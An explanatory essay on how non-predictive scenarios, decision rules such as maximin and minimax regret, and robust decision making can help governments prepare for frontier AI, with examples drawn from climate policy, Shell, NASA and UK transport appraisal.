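# Non-predictive scenarios in AI governance and how they prepare decision-makers

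## What a non-predictive scenario is

A non-predictive scenario is an account of a possible future that follows from stated assumptions, written without claiming that this future will happen. Decision-makers use it to work out what they would need if it did. Military planners, oil companies and transport planners wrote such scenarios for decades before governments, think tanks and AI developers began writing them about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time.

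A scenario consists of assumptions, a sequence of causes and effects, and the situation that results. One invented example starts from the assumptions that AI developers keep building large data centres and that new connections to the national electricity grid stay scarce. The developers install gas turbines on their own sites, which raises gas prices in the surrounding regions, and households protest about their bills. In the winter of 2029, the energy minister has to choose between rationing gas to the data centres and subsidising the households. A reader who doubts this outcome can trace it back to the step or assumption they reject. The scenario does not include an estimate of how likely the outcome is.

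Published definitions differ mainly in which part they stress. *Scenario*, a glossary entry from EFRAG, the body that advises on the European Union's sustainability-reporting standards, stresses a consistent set of assumptions about driving forces such as prices and the rate of technological change. A guide from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, quotes an older definition that covers all three parts: the present state of a system, its possible or desirable future states, and the events that could lead from one to the other. Consistency matters in both definitions, and *Future of work in 2050* repeats three checks for it from the management scholar Paul Schoemaker. He would discard a scenario if its trends do not fit the same time frame, its outcomes contradict each other, or it puts major players in positions they would be unlikely to take. The grid story would fail the last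 check if the minister did nothing while voters lost their heating.

Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, looked for what the many definitions have in common. They searched a library of scenario literature dating back to 1967 for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are", found 405 passages, kept the 77 that defined the term and counted the words in them. They derived six questions from the most common words. Does the text concern the future? Does it deal with outside forces largely beyond its users' control? Is it a narrative? Is it plausible? Does it belong to a systematically prepared set? Do the members of that set differ in a way that matters?

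A story published alone fails the last two criteria. These two also have the least support in the count. Words about sets and differences made up 21 per cent of the vocabulary, compared with 45 per cent for words about the future and its outside forces, and most of the texts came from a single school of planning. It seems better to require a set for a scenario exercise than for each scenario. Comparing options requires several scenarios, but one story can have assumptions, a causal chain and an outcome on its own.

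### Forecasts, projections and other neighbours

A forecast is a claim about what will happen or how likely it is. "Data centres will probably use a tenth of the country's electricity by 2030" is a forecast that anyone can check in 2030. The OTexts textbook section *Scenario forecasting* contrasts methods for predicting a likely outcome with scenario-based work, in which any one scenario may have a low probability.

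Conditional forecasts are closer to non-predictive scenarios because they also start with an "if". FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the documentation for a forecasting tool, describes how a user supplies a condition and the tool forecasts the outcome both with and without it. The user gets two estimates, whereas a scenario with the same "if" would describe how the condition brings about the outcome.

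A projection extends a quantity into the future under a fixed rule. For example, an analyst might assume no change of policy and extend the last three years' growth in data-centre demand to 2035. Such baselines take less time to produce than other kinds of scenario, according to *Managing uncertainty*, a review of work on food systems, but they cope poorly with the long term and with changes in the system itself. Scenarios often include a projection, which supplies a figure, and the narrative explains why that figure might rise or stall.

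In a sensitivity test, the same analyst halves the growth rate, keeps every other input fixed, and checks how much the 2035 figure changes. A scenario writer lets several things change together, because a gas shortage that raises prices will also affect what developers build and what voters demand.

A threat model describes who or what could do harm, what they could damage and how, so that defenders can prevent it. For the grid, it might describe intruders who seize a large data centre's control software and cut its demand to zero within a second, upsetting the balance between supply and demand. The engineers who write it do not need to work out the politics of 2029 or the price of gas. A scenario can include such an attack as one event in a longer chain.

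Fiction is harder to distinguish from a non-predictive scenario, because scenario writers borrow its form. For *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked 119 news consumers, technology developers and content creators in the European Union to each write a fictional scenario of about 300 words, set five years ahead, in which generative AI harms the news environment. Each scenario needed a setting, characters and a plot. The researchers told participants that they would judge the texts on being specific, believable and plausible as well as creative, and offered a bonus for the best tenth. A scenario writer has to explain what made an event possible, whereas a novelist may let a machine come to life in a thunderstorm because the plot needs it.

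### Predictive, explorative and normative scenarios

The most widely used division comes from *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), by Lena Börjeson and her colleagues, which sorts scenarios by what the user wants to know. Predictive scenarios are for users who ask what will happen, explorative scenarios for those who ask what can happen, and normative scenarios for those who ask how to reach a specific target. For the grid, a utility ordering transformers for next year wants a predictive scenario, a ministry reviewing its emergency powers wants an explorative one, and a government that has promised to run every data centre on clean power by 2040 wants a normative one. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios* are explorative.

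FoAM's *scenario methods* lists two variants of each type. Predictive scenarios include forecasts and what-if studies. Explorative scenarios are external if they cover only forces outside the user's control, and strategic if they also include the user's own policies. Normative scenarios are preserving if the present system can reach the target, and transforming if the target requires a different system.

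Non-predictive scenarios are the explorative and normative kinds. The qualifier is needed because some people also use "scenario" for predictions, so readers cannot tell from the word alone whether they are reading a claim about likelihood. Börjeson and her colleagues included predictive work because many practitioners use the word that way, though they noted that the early scenario writers Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener would have objected. In the AI literature, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, also uses the word predictively when it asks for the "most likely scenarios" for the development of transformative AI.

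Three recent works about AI are difficult to classify. Judged by their labels, *AI 2027*, a detailed story that its authors call their best guess, would be predictive. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which is labelled a recommendation, would be normative. The Citrini memo, a thought exercise about AI and the economy with a notice that it is not a prediction, would be explorative. The University of Bordeaux's glossary page *Exploratory scenarios* supports classifying *AI 2027* as predictive, since it places "most likely" scenarios in that category.

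Readers can use a scenario differently from how it was intended, which blurs the line between predictive and non-predictive work. An official can use a best guess exploratively by asking what her department would do if the events in its third chapter happened, without judging whether they will. An investor who reads a thought exercise and sells shares the same afternoon has treated it as evidence about the future, even if a notice at the top says it is not a forecast. A recommended plan can also contain a forecast, because it has to include some account of how rivals and voters would respond to it.

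Börjeson and her colleagues classify scenarios by use, and they count as users the people who write a scenario, those who take up an existing one, and its intended audience, even if they never asked for it. The same text can therefore be of different types for different people. This seems right, but a scenario's content limits how it can be classified. "A 70 per cent chance by 2030" is a forecast even with a disclaimer, and a reader may fairly hold the writer to it. The label does establish which claims the writers have agreed to answer for. One should judge a work's accuracy by its content, and whether it did somebody good or harm by its use.

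People can use a scenario in a way that doesn't match its content, as happened with *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report built on a computer model of population, resources and pollution. In *The field of scenarios*, Goeminne and Mutombo blame the later distrust of the report largely on the public, who took its trends for a forecast when they described where the world was heading if no profound change occurred. That account is sympathetic to the report, and a critic could answer that a curve running to collapse invites the misreading. Either way, the report became known as a failed forecast. Hybrid forms of scenario are also common in practice, according to van Notten's (2003) typology.

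### Origins at RAND and Shell

Herman Kahn, a physicist and mathematician, studied nuclear war in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US military. He wrote stories about how such a war might begin and unfold, as if people in the future were telling them, and traced the points at which a crisis could grow or subside. He called these stories "scenarios", a term from the cinema. By one account that Spaniol and Rowland relay, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the word, which Hollywood had by then replaced with "screenplay", and Kahn liked it because it emphasised making a story more than forecasting.

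In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Wiener defined scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events, meant to draw attention to "causal processes and points of decision". The focus on points of decision explains much of the later practice, because a scenario is useful where it reaches a moment when somebody could have acted differently. The book also contains plain forecasting, including a list of one hundred technical innovations "very likely" to arrive in the last third of the century. In France, over the same years, Gaston Berger developed *la prospective*, a method that used normative scenarios to guide public policy.

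Pierre Wack brought the approach into business at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, starting in 1971. Corporate plans at the time usually rested on a single "official future", often a straight-line projection of current trends. Wack's group gave managers a few contrasting accounts of the world outside the company, to change how they thought about that world before they chose a strategy. The 1973 oil shock showed why companies needed to consider alternatives, and many large firms adopted the technique afterwards. The work at Shell grew into the school called "intuitive logics", which remains the most prominent method. In it, groups develop a small number of stories through discussion and judge them by their plausibility.

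Shell's reputation should not count for too much as evidence, because the support for its success is anecdotal and comes mostly from the company. One internal finding is more informative because it was unflattering. In the early 1980s, a team under Shell planner Arie de Geus audited the company's use of scenarios and asked why they so seldom led to changes in strategy. The team blamed the decision-making that followed the scenarios much more than the scenarios themselves.

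### Deep uncertainty and the people who decide

Kahn had no record to calculate from, because no two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war. A motor insurer cannot know which drivers will crash either, but it has records of millions of past accidents and an established method for setting premiums from them.

Planners call the situation Kahn faced deep uncertainty. Guivarch cites Robert Lempert's definition, in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that describes how the system will develop, the probabilities of its main variables, or the value of the alternative outcomes. Any one of these is enough. For example, two ministries may accept the same model of the electricity market but disagree about how much a blackout matters compared with a lost investment.

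Frontier AI raises all three problems. Specialists disagree about how more computing power and better training turn into new abilities, which is a dispute about the model. They also disagree about when systems will reach a given ability, and governments, companies and citizens differ over how much harm delay would do. As Kieslich and colleagues point out, nobody knows for certain how the technology will develop, how people will use it or what it will do to society, and the problem is worse because each of these can alter the others. Planners can still rely on some facts in every scenario, such as the years it takes to build a power station.

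The decision-makers include ministers and the officials who draft laws for them, regulators, security agencies, the executives and boards of AI companies, and the people who run hospitals, banks and power grids. Their powers differ, so each has different work to do in the same scenario. For example, a company's board can postpone a model's release the same day, but a minister who wants the same result may first need a statute, and the model may have been on sale for a year by the time parliament passes one.

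### Preparation as an outcome

Preparation here means the plans, authority, resources and rehearsed options that let a decision-maker act sooner or better. For the energy minister in the grid story, it would mean a drafted rationing order, the legal power to issue it, money set aside for households, and staff who have practised the procedure. An outsider can check whether these exist. It is harder to tell whether they would speed up or improve the response, and a drill or a real emergency gives better evidence of that than documents do.

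Changing what officials believe is different from giving them the power to act. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) lists several benefits that researchers have reported from scenario work: it updates managers' mental models, reveals hidden assumptions, encourages systems thinking and increases trust among participants. Each may help, but an official can leave a workshop convinced that a gas shortage is a serious possibility and have no more power to ration gas than before. The reverse also happens, when a minister who thinks the shortage improbable signs the standby order because doing so has little downside.

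Participants' enjoyment of a session is even weaker evidence that it prepared them. Completing the exercise doesn't show that either. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study by Wade and co-authors that illustrates this, using the public reports of 24 large Australian companies in six sectors exposed to climate risk. Many treated mandated climate scenarios as a disclosure task, most gave little detail on their assumptions, and only some could point to concrete changes in investment, business model or risk management. Public reports may leave out internal decisions, so the study could understate what the firms did. But it uses the right test, which is whether the organisation now has something new or does something differently.

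In a contrasting case from NASA, scenarios may have influenced strategy even though leaders rejected them. In 2005 a new director of the Johnson Space Center, the agency's base for human spaceflight, asked for a twenty-year strategy. A team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios that took account of emerging commercial and foreign space capabilities. The leaders rejected them at a retreat in 2006, and many thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. But one of the rejected ideas, that the centre should act as an "integrator" between NASA and outside partners, began to gain support at the retreat and afterwards. The centre later formed alliances, created the post of chief technologist and entered partnerships with industry. González and Heracleous, who published the case, credit the scenarios with starting this shift. Their evidence comes from one organisation, described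 from within by a researcher with more than thirty years at NASA, and the growth of commercial spaceflight might have led the centre to make the same changes without the scenarios.

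## Whether one can prepare without probabilities

The energy minister in the grid story can draft a rationing order without knowing how likely a shortage is, because drafting costs very little. A ministry that wants to hire two hundred AI specialists, or make developers apply for licences, must justify a much larger cost, and the treasury will ask how likely the danger is.

Advocates of scenario work argue that although nobody has reliable probabilities for how advanced AI will develop, planners can still judge how a policy would perform within each scenario. They add that some policies perform acceptably in all the scenarios, so governments and companies can start on those before anyone agrees on the probabilities. The argument holds for a useful share of preparation, but it doesn't remove probabilities from planning entirely.

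### How unreliable the probabilities are

Published forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive vary widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. It cites a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. The same survey's median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later, though the two milestones sound similar. Even with the definition held constant, the framing of the question could move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

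Nobody can check these estimates against outcomes either, because AGI, like the nuclear war Kahn wrote about, has no past cases. Sarma and colleagues also cite a study of 95 predictions about AI, which found that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed.

Trained forecasters have struggled too, according to Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that studies AI scenarios. One analysis of a 2019 tournament on AI progress found that users of the forecasting site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance. The tournament is old and covers one set of questions, and a study of other AI questions found better results for Metaculus users. The Forecasting Research Institute later had superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, debate the risks from AI with subject experts for months. The two groups had incentives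 to persuade each other, but their views did not converge. This suggests that a government that waits for agreed probabilities may decide too late to make a difference.

Unreliable estimates can still contain information. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as robust signals and specific arrival dates as weak ones. They also take the shift towards earlier dates seriously, because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models. An official can reasonably refuse to choose between probabilities of 12 and 18 per cent and still reject an estimate of one in a million.

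### Judging a policy within a scenario

An official who assumes rapid progress can ask how a licensing law would perform without first asking whether that progress will happen. The official still has to predict whether developers would comply, move abroad or challenge the law in court, so any claim about what the law would achieve is a conditional forecast. *Scenario planning*, a review post on the online forum LessWrong, points out that even grouping events into one scenario is an implicit conditional forecast, because it implies that if some of them occur, the others probably will too.

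It is usually easier to judge what would happen if AGI arrived than when it will arrive. Two advisers whose forecasts for AGI differ by thirty years may agree that a regulator without technical staff would handle it badly. They may still disagree about whether licensing would slow dangerous work or just move it elsewhere.

The judgement is harder when factors interact. Convergence Analysis gives the example of a planner who might prefer AGI in twenty years to AGI in five, and also prefer AI safety to be an easy technical problem. If safety is easy, however, AGI in five years might be better, because its benefits would come sooner. A planner who scored timing and difficulty separately would miss this. Hua and Belfield had to deal with interactions when they examined how well European competition law would work under different courses of AI development. Their factors produced 486 combinations,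 too many to assess individually, so they mostly assessed each factor on its own.

### Three decision rules

Suppose a government can wait, build response capacity by hiring evaluators and rehearsing emergency powers, or impose strict licensing on AI developers. Its officials consider three scenarios, in which AI progress plateaus, continues steadily or becomes rapid. They agree on a score for each option in each scenario, where higher is better. All the scores are invented.

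| Option | Plateau | Steady | Rapid | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 4 | −20 | −20 | 24 |
| Build response capacity | 7 | 6 | −4 | −4 | 8 |
| Strict licensing | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 10 |

**Maximin** selects the option a whose lowest score u(a, s) across all scenarios s is highest. The options' lowest scores are −20, −4 and 0, so maximin selects licensing.

**Minimax regret** selects the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between an option's score in a scenario and the best score available there. The best available scores in the three scenarios are 10, 6 and 4. If progress is rapid, a government that waited gets −20 when it could have had 4, a regret of 24. Capacity has regrets of 3, 0 and 8, and licensing has regrets of 10, 1 and 0. The rule selects capacity because its largest regret, 8, is the smallest of the three maximums.

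**Expected value** multiplies each score by the probability of its scenario and adds the results. It is the only one of the three that needs probabilities.

Maximin and minimax regret give different results here because they reflect different attitudes to loss, neither of which follows from the facts about AI. Maximin would select licensing even if everyone thought rapid progress had a one-in-a-million chance, and it gives no weight to the ten points that licensing gives up if progress stalls. Such caution makes sense when the worst outcome would be ruinous and irreversible. Minimax regret better suits a government that expects an inquiry to compare its decision with what it could have done.

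Searching for a robust option also requires someone to decide what counts as acceptable. Capacity and licensing are both robust if officials can tolerate any score above −5, but only licensing is robust if they insist on at least 0.

If every scenario gets the same weight, the expected value of each option depends on how the scenario writers divide up the possibilities. With the original scenarios, capacity and licensing tie at 3, and waiting scores −2. If the writers then split rapid progress into two versions, one led by companies and one by states, with the same scores as before, rapid progress gets twice the weight of each other scenario. Licensing now averages 3.25 and capacity only 1.25.

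### How the choice of scenarios affects the result

Suppose a reviewer considers rapid progress far-fetched and removes it from the original table. The largest regrets become 2 for waiting, 3 for capacity and 10 for licensing, so waiting becomes the minimax regret choice. The maximin choice also changes, from licensing to capacity. The reviewer hasn't altered a score or stated a probability, but removing the scenario has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

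Choosing the set therefore means judging which futures deserve attention, partly by how likely they are. *Scenario planning* reports a guideline, offered by the scenario planner Peter Schwartz among others, that the scenarios in a set should be about equally likely. Probabilities of 25, 35 and 40 per cent would be acceptable, but 1, 10 and 89 per cent would not. Anyone who follows the guideline has to estimate probabilities at least roughly, even if the finished scenarios contain none.

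I would not apply that guideline to dangers with severe consequences. Suppose the plateau has a probability of 50 per cent, steady progress 45 per cent and rapid progress 5 per cent. The guideline would exclude rapid progress, which is only a tenth as likely as the plateau, and minimax regret would then favour waiting. But with all three scenarios included, building capacity has a higher expected value than waiting (6.0 against 5.8), because waiting carries a 5 per cent chance of losing 20 points.

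The opposite error is to keep adding more extreme scenarios until they justify the most cautious option. Under maximin, one terrible enough scenario can determine the choice, however improbable it is. Sarma and colleagues raise a related concern about the common claim that under-preparing for AGI does more harm than over-preparing. Taken to its extreme, the claim can justify almost any precaution, because someone can always point to a remote catastrophe. They add that the harm from over-preparing is easy to overlook, since nobody can count the innovations that a bad rule prevented.

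### When a rough range is enough

Officials often need much less than an exact probability. Keep only the plateau and rapid progress, and let p be the probability of rapid progress. The expected values are:

- waiting: 10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p
- capacity: 7(1 − p) − 4p = 7 − 11p
- licensing: 0(1 − p) + 4p = 4p

Capacity beats waiting when p is above 3/19 (about 0.16) and beats licensing when p is below 7/15 (about 0.47). Two officials who put the probability of rapid progress at 20 per cent and 40 per cent can therefore support capacity for the same reason. At 10 per cent waiting is better, so if a third official gives that estimate, the group knows that this is the disagreement it has to discuss.

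These limits depend on the other values in the table. If steady progress is included again with a probability of 0.40, capacity is best when rapid progress has a probability between about 0.05 and 0.31. If the loss from waiting under rapid progress is 10 points instead of 20, the lower limit in the two-scenario case rises from 0.16 to 0.33. Officials who argue only about probabilities may overlook a disagreement about consequences that affects the decision just as much.

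### The 2001 dispute over climate scenarios

Budgets are the hardest case for planning without probabilities. A ministry with a fixed sum may want to pay for specialist staff, retraining for displaced workers and an emergency reserve for sudden disruption. It can't fund all three fully, and the more it puts into the reserve, the more weight it gives to the possibility of rapid AI progress. On this view, planners who refuse to state probabilities still use them implicitly, which prevents anyone from checking them.

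Climate scientists had this argument in 2001. The year before, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had published a report with 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions in the twenty-first century. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) describes how the report's writers used six computer models and a wide range of assumptions. They held that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of the scenarios, and that the full range was the best description of the uncertainty.

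The Stanford climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that May that combating global warming required an assessment of how likely it was (*What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, 2001). The IPCC (2007) later summarised the case for having experts assign the probabilities, which is that decision-makers will otherwise assign their own without the established techniques for controlling bias. Something like this happened among scientists when some modellers treated the panel's emissions scenarios as equally likely, although the panel had not presented them that way.

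Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied in July that researchers should study all the potential outcomes rather than try to guess the most likely one. Nakicenovic was the lead author of the scenario report. The IPCC also gives the reasoning for this side, which is that climate change involves deep uncertainty that probabilities drawn from experts may misrepresent. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, considered it largely intractable to predict how people will act in response to the forecasts themselves, as when a forecast of high emissions leads a government to cut them. They suggested combining scenarios with conditional probabilities.

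Schneider's later work contains evidence for both positions. In his US Senate testimony, *The Case for Climate Change Action*, Schneider (2003) compared two emissions scenarios that differed mainly in technology, one with heavy use of fossil fuels and one with rapid technological change that cut emissions. He ran each with a low, a middle and a high estimate of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles (1.1, 2.0 and 6.8 °C). For this exercise, he called warming above 3.5 °C dangerous. In the fossil-fuel scenario, warming passed that level before 2100 under both the middle and the high estimate.

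Schneider told the senators that the likelihood of crossing the line was quite sensitive to the scenarios and estimates an analyst chose, which was close to his opponents' complaint. A senator deciding how much to spend on cutting emissions would have wanted a joint probability, but Schneider could not give one because the emissions scenarios had no probabilities to combine with those for warming. He expected researchers to produce such figures, but he also expected them to remain controversial and dependent on their assumptions for a long time.

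I think that Schneider was right about what budgets require, and that Grubler and Nakicenovic were right to distrust a single agreed distribution. Three weeks after Grubler and Nakicenovic's reply, Lempert and Schlesinger offered a way to act while the dispute continued, in a letter to *Nature* titled *Climate-change Strategy Needs to Be Robust* (2001). A climate policy has to be acceptable to groups with many different estimates of likelihood, so they recommended strategies that work reasonably well across a wide range of scenarios.

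This suggests that the ministry can spend its AI budget on specialist staff first, if they would be useful whether progress is slow or fast. It then needs rough scenario weights only to divide the rest between retraining and the emergency fund, which are useful in different scenarios. The ministry should publish the weights so that critics can recalculate the split with different ones.

The argument returned to *Nature* nearly two decades later. *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* (2020), a letter about climate risk, defends methods that allow necessary short-term preparations while leaving room to change course if emissions turn out higher or lower. It does so partly on the practical grounds that relying on a single scenario can itself cause inertia and delay. The letter also lists factors other than likelihood that shape a policy choice, including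 tolerance for risk and the lead time of the measures. In AI governance, for example, a government that needs six years to train enough AI evaluators can't wait for all the evidence before deciding.

### Robust decision making

Some critics accept the scenario approach but think a handful of scenarios is far too few. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues with 14 factors and a total of 47 possible values, which give 15,116,544 combinations. The researchers reduced these to four narratives using an expert survey and a computer. A policy could succeed in all four and still fail in a scenario nobody wrote. Because the narratives rely on experts' forecasts, any weaknesses in those forecasts carry over, and the approach does not fully avoid the problem of unreliable prediction.

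The remedy these critics propose is robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and his colleagues developed at RAND. Lempert and colleagues contrast it with what they call "predict-then-act", in which analysts first estimate the probabilities of future conditions and then rank policies by their expected results. Robust decision making starts from the policies:

1. Analysts choose the available options and build a computer model of what each would do under different conditions.
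2. They run each option through a large number of cases, often thousands, with different combinations of inputs.
3. They separate the cases in which an option did well from those in which it did badly, and look for what the bad cases have in common.
4. They search for an inexpensive addition to the policy that would protect against those cases, and test the revised version.
5. They work out how likely the remaining bad conditions would have to be before another option became preferable.

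Suppose strict AI licensing failed mainly when developers could move their work abroad within a year. The government could then try to agree common rules with neighbouring countries and run the model again. If licensing still failed in some cases, ministers would know which future they were accepting as a risk.

Decision-makers can consider probabilities at the end of the analysis, when rough estimates may be enough to choose between strategies. In a climate study that Lempert and colleagues describe, the best near-term strategy for cutting emissions depended mainly on two probabilities, that of severe climate damage and that of large swings in the climate. Policymakers could compare their own estimates of these with the thresholds at which another strategy became better. The limits of 0.16 and 0.47 in the invented example can be used in the same way. Lempert and colleagues prefer to present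 probabilities this way because people tend to treat any published distribution as a true measure of how likely events are.

Analysts have used the method for real planning problems, and transport appraisers apply related robustness tests. Scientia's profile *Dr Robert Lempert* reports that in 2012 two of Lempert's RAND colleagues helped the US Bureau of Reclamation study the next fifty years of the Colorado River Basin.

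The method is harder to apply to AI governance. A river planner has measurements of past flows and knows how reservoirs behave, but nobody has a comparable model of how rival governments would react to a breakthrough in AI. Lempert and colleagues admit that analysts make subjective choices about the models, the range of inputs and the policies they test, and they advise reviewers to ask what the analysts left out. If a model contains a mistake, ten thousand runs of it can all repeat that mistake. Lempert and colleagues also concede that predict-then-act is probably more useful where science can set firm limits on a problem, or where there are few ways to hedge against several dangers at once. For now, I would trust robust decision making more for the electricity demand of data centres than for the politics of an arms race.

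### Recommendations for AI planning

Having a way to search for AI policies that do well across scenarios doesn't show that any exist. Convergence Analysis recommends judging strategies against both threat models, which describe how a catastrophe could come about, and theories of victory, which describe how people could avert one. It suggests that theories of victory may be more useful, because designing a strategy to reach a particular outcome is simpler than designing one to avoid many.

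It also concedes that, while an ideal strategy would work in every scenario, a real one will probably work in some and fail in others, and planners would then have to decide which group of scenarios is likelier. It therefore presents scenario planning as a complement to forecasting. Scenarios can show which uncertain events would change the choice of strategy, and forecasters can concentrate on those.

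Sarma and colleagues are more optimistic about finding robust options. They argue that technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, tracking of capability trends and forums for international coordination would be valuable whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, and even if it comes from technology quite unlike today's. They treat other policies as dependent on timing, such as aggressive near-term safety requirements, which assume that AGI will come soon, and a wait-and-see policy on jobs, which assumes that it will not.

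The list of preparations from Sarma and colleagues is less robust if the set of scenarios includes very fast progress. They note that some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, and that many of these preparations might not mature in time if those leaders are right. A government would get little from a five-year training programme if the decisive events came in year two. Sarma and colleagues conclude that governments should begin immediately and favour actions they can carry out quickly.

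Their report, for which language models wrote most of the first draft under the direction of human researchers who checked and revised it, makes eight recommendations. Three concern the use of forecasts:

- **Use forecasts to structure scenarios.** Planners should prepare for situations that are plausible, consequential and challenging, especially where preparation is lacking. Defence planners do this for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. "Plausible" still requires a rough judgement of likelihood.
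- **Ask conditional questions.** A 20 per cent chance of an event tells a minister little about whether a given action would change that chance. Forecasters should instead estimate how the outlook would differ under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices.
- **Set triggers for reassessment.** One example is an AI system that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own. Another is AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would require planners to revise scenarios that assume slow progress.

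The conditional questions would help most with scoring a policy within each scenario, which is the weakest part of the scenario method. Officials could see where experts disagree about the policy itself and not just about the date of AGI, though the questions would not make the experts' answers reliable.

The other five recommendations are meant to improve the forecasts. Sarma and colleagues want funders to support a wider range of methods, independent tests of influential models and continuing evaluation of AI capabilities outside the leading companies. They also want monitoring more frequent than annual reviews, and standard measures within AI companies of how far AI is automating their research. Better forecasts would still help a government with a robust plan decide when to change the parts that depend on timing.

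The right trigger differs by policy area. Sarma and colleagues would tie security measures to what AI systems have been shown to be able to do, even before release, because a model that helps design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Retraining and unemployment support can respond to observed changes in jobs and wages, if the government has already built the programmes. Support for research and infrastructure should continue regardless of forecasts, since stopping and restarting it is expensive.

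Sarma and colleagues advise against triggers that automatically set off a fixed response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered tests designed to last for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. Sarma and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of specifying thresholds in advance and agreeing on what it means when a system crosses them. Their caution is reasonable for drastic measures, but the same history suggests that officials may ignore a trigger that commits them to nothing. A government could leave the response open but fix in advance who must meet, how soon, and which decisions they must make.

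## Scenarios in transport and infrastructure planning

When the UK government appraises a new road, it normally counts the costs and benefits over 60 years. Nobody knows how many people will drive in the 2080s, or whether cars will still need drivers. Ministers still have to decide whether to build the road, and British transport officials have spent more than a decade working scenarios into the procedure they use to advise ministers.

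### Predict and provide

In the older practice, which planners call "predict and provide", they forecast traffic and then build enough road to carry it. The British government published at least 14 sets of national road traffic forecasts between 1969 and 2018. The later ones relied mainly on population, income and the price of fuel, because a larger and richer population with cheaper fuel would drive further. If the forecast exceeded a road's capacity, planners had an argument for widening it.

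The forecasts tended to be too high. The transport academic Phil Goodwin pointed out in 2012 that the central estimates, which forecasters treated as most likely, had never been the closest to actual traffic. The Department for Transport's *National Road Traffic Projections 2022* acknowledged past over-forecasting and reported a review suggesting that the model's input data had contributed to it. In *DfT's National Road Traffic Projections stir up road building debate*, Stonham (2022) expected critics to object that the errors had consistently been in one direction.

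The middle growth rate in the department's 2018 traffic forecasts was less than a third of the rate in its 1989 forecasts. *DfT embraces scenario-based road traffic forecasts for uncertain world* (Forster, 2015) reported a range of 19 to 55 per cent growth in England between 2010 and 2040, or roughly 0.6 to 1.5 per cent a year. In the central scenario of 2022, traffic in England and Wales grows by 22 per cent between 2025 and 2060, which is just under 0.6 per cent a year. The areas and periods differ, so the comparison is rough, but the central scenario's rate in 2022 was about the same as the lowest rate in the 2015 range.

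The model's inputs may have contributed more to the error than the model itself. When the Department for Transport tested the model on historical data, its estimate of 2003 traffic was within 3.7 per cent of the true figure. That test used actual population and income figures, which a forecaster looking 35 years ahead does not have. Official projections of both have since fallen.

An inflated traffic forecast makes a new road look like better value than it is, because it overstates future traffic on the existing road and therefore the delays that the new one would remove. Building the road can also hide part of the error. Faster journeys encourage people to make trips they would otherwise have skipped, and the extra traffic seems to confirm the forecast.

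Decision-makers often saw a single figure with little indication of how far it might be wrong. *Uncertainty stocktake scoping phase*, a paper on transport modelling, quotes a 2013 National Audit Office recommendation about High Speed 2, a planned railway. The auditors advised the Department for Transport and the company behind the line to give ranges for the economic case instead of a point estimate.

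### Decide and provide

Glenn Lyons, a British transport researcher, and his colleagues have promoted an alternative called "decide and provide". Planners first decide what they want the transport system to achieve, then look for measures that would achieve it across a range of possible futures.

Suppose a town expects more patients to drive to its hospital. Planners using "predict and provide" would forecast the number of cars in 2045 and widen the road to fit them. Planners using "decide and provide" might set the goal that every resident can reach the hospital within 30 minutes, and compare a wider road with bus lanes or a second clinic. They would test each option in a future where traffic grows quickly and in one where many appointments move online. The goal makes this a normative exercise, but the tests use explorative scenarios.

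*The Use of Scenarios in Transport Modelling and Appraisal*, a 2026 think-piece by Rohr and Batley that the department commissioned, matches each approach to a level of uncertainty. Rohr and Batley consider "predict and provide" valid when planners know the future conditions or can give them credible probabilities. They call it untenable when planners can do neither, and recommend judging options in those cases by how robust they are.

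Under decide and provide, people argue less about the forecast and more about the goal. Residents who depend on their cars may reject a goal of less traffic, and scenarios cannot settle that dispute. A council can also choose a goal that its measures would meet only if people changed their habits on their own. Testing the measures in a scenario where habits stay the same would reveal this.

### How a road scheme is appraised

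Officials compare the world with a scheme against the world without it, and they have to make that comparison separately in each scenario. Rohr and Batley describe the usual procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Analysts model travel in the area for a recent year. The model estimates how many trips people make, where they go, how they travel and which route they take. The analysts adjust it until it matches observed traffic.
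2. They choose a scenario and enter its assumptions, such as population, incomes and fuel prices.
3. They run the model without the scheme, for the year the road would open and for at least one later year. This is the "do-minimum" case.
4. They run it again for the same years with the scheme added, which is the "do-something" case.
5. They put a money value on the differences, such as shorter journeys, and estimate the years they did not model. They give less weight to later years and compare the total benefits with the cost.
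6. They repeat steps 2 to 5 for every other scenario.

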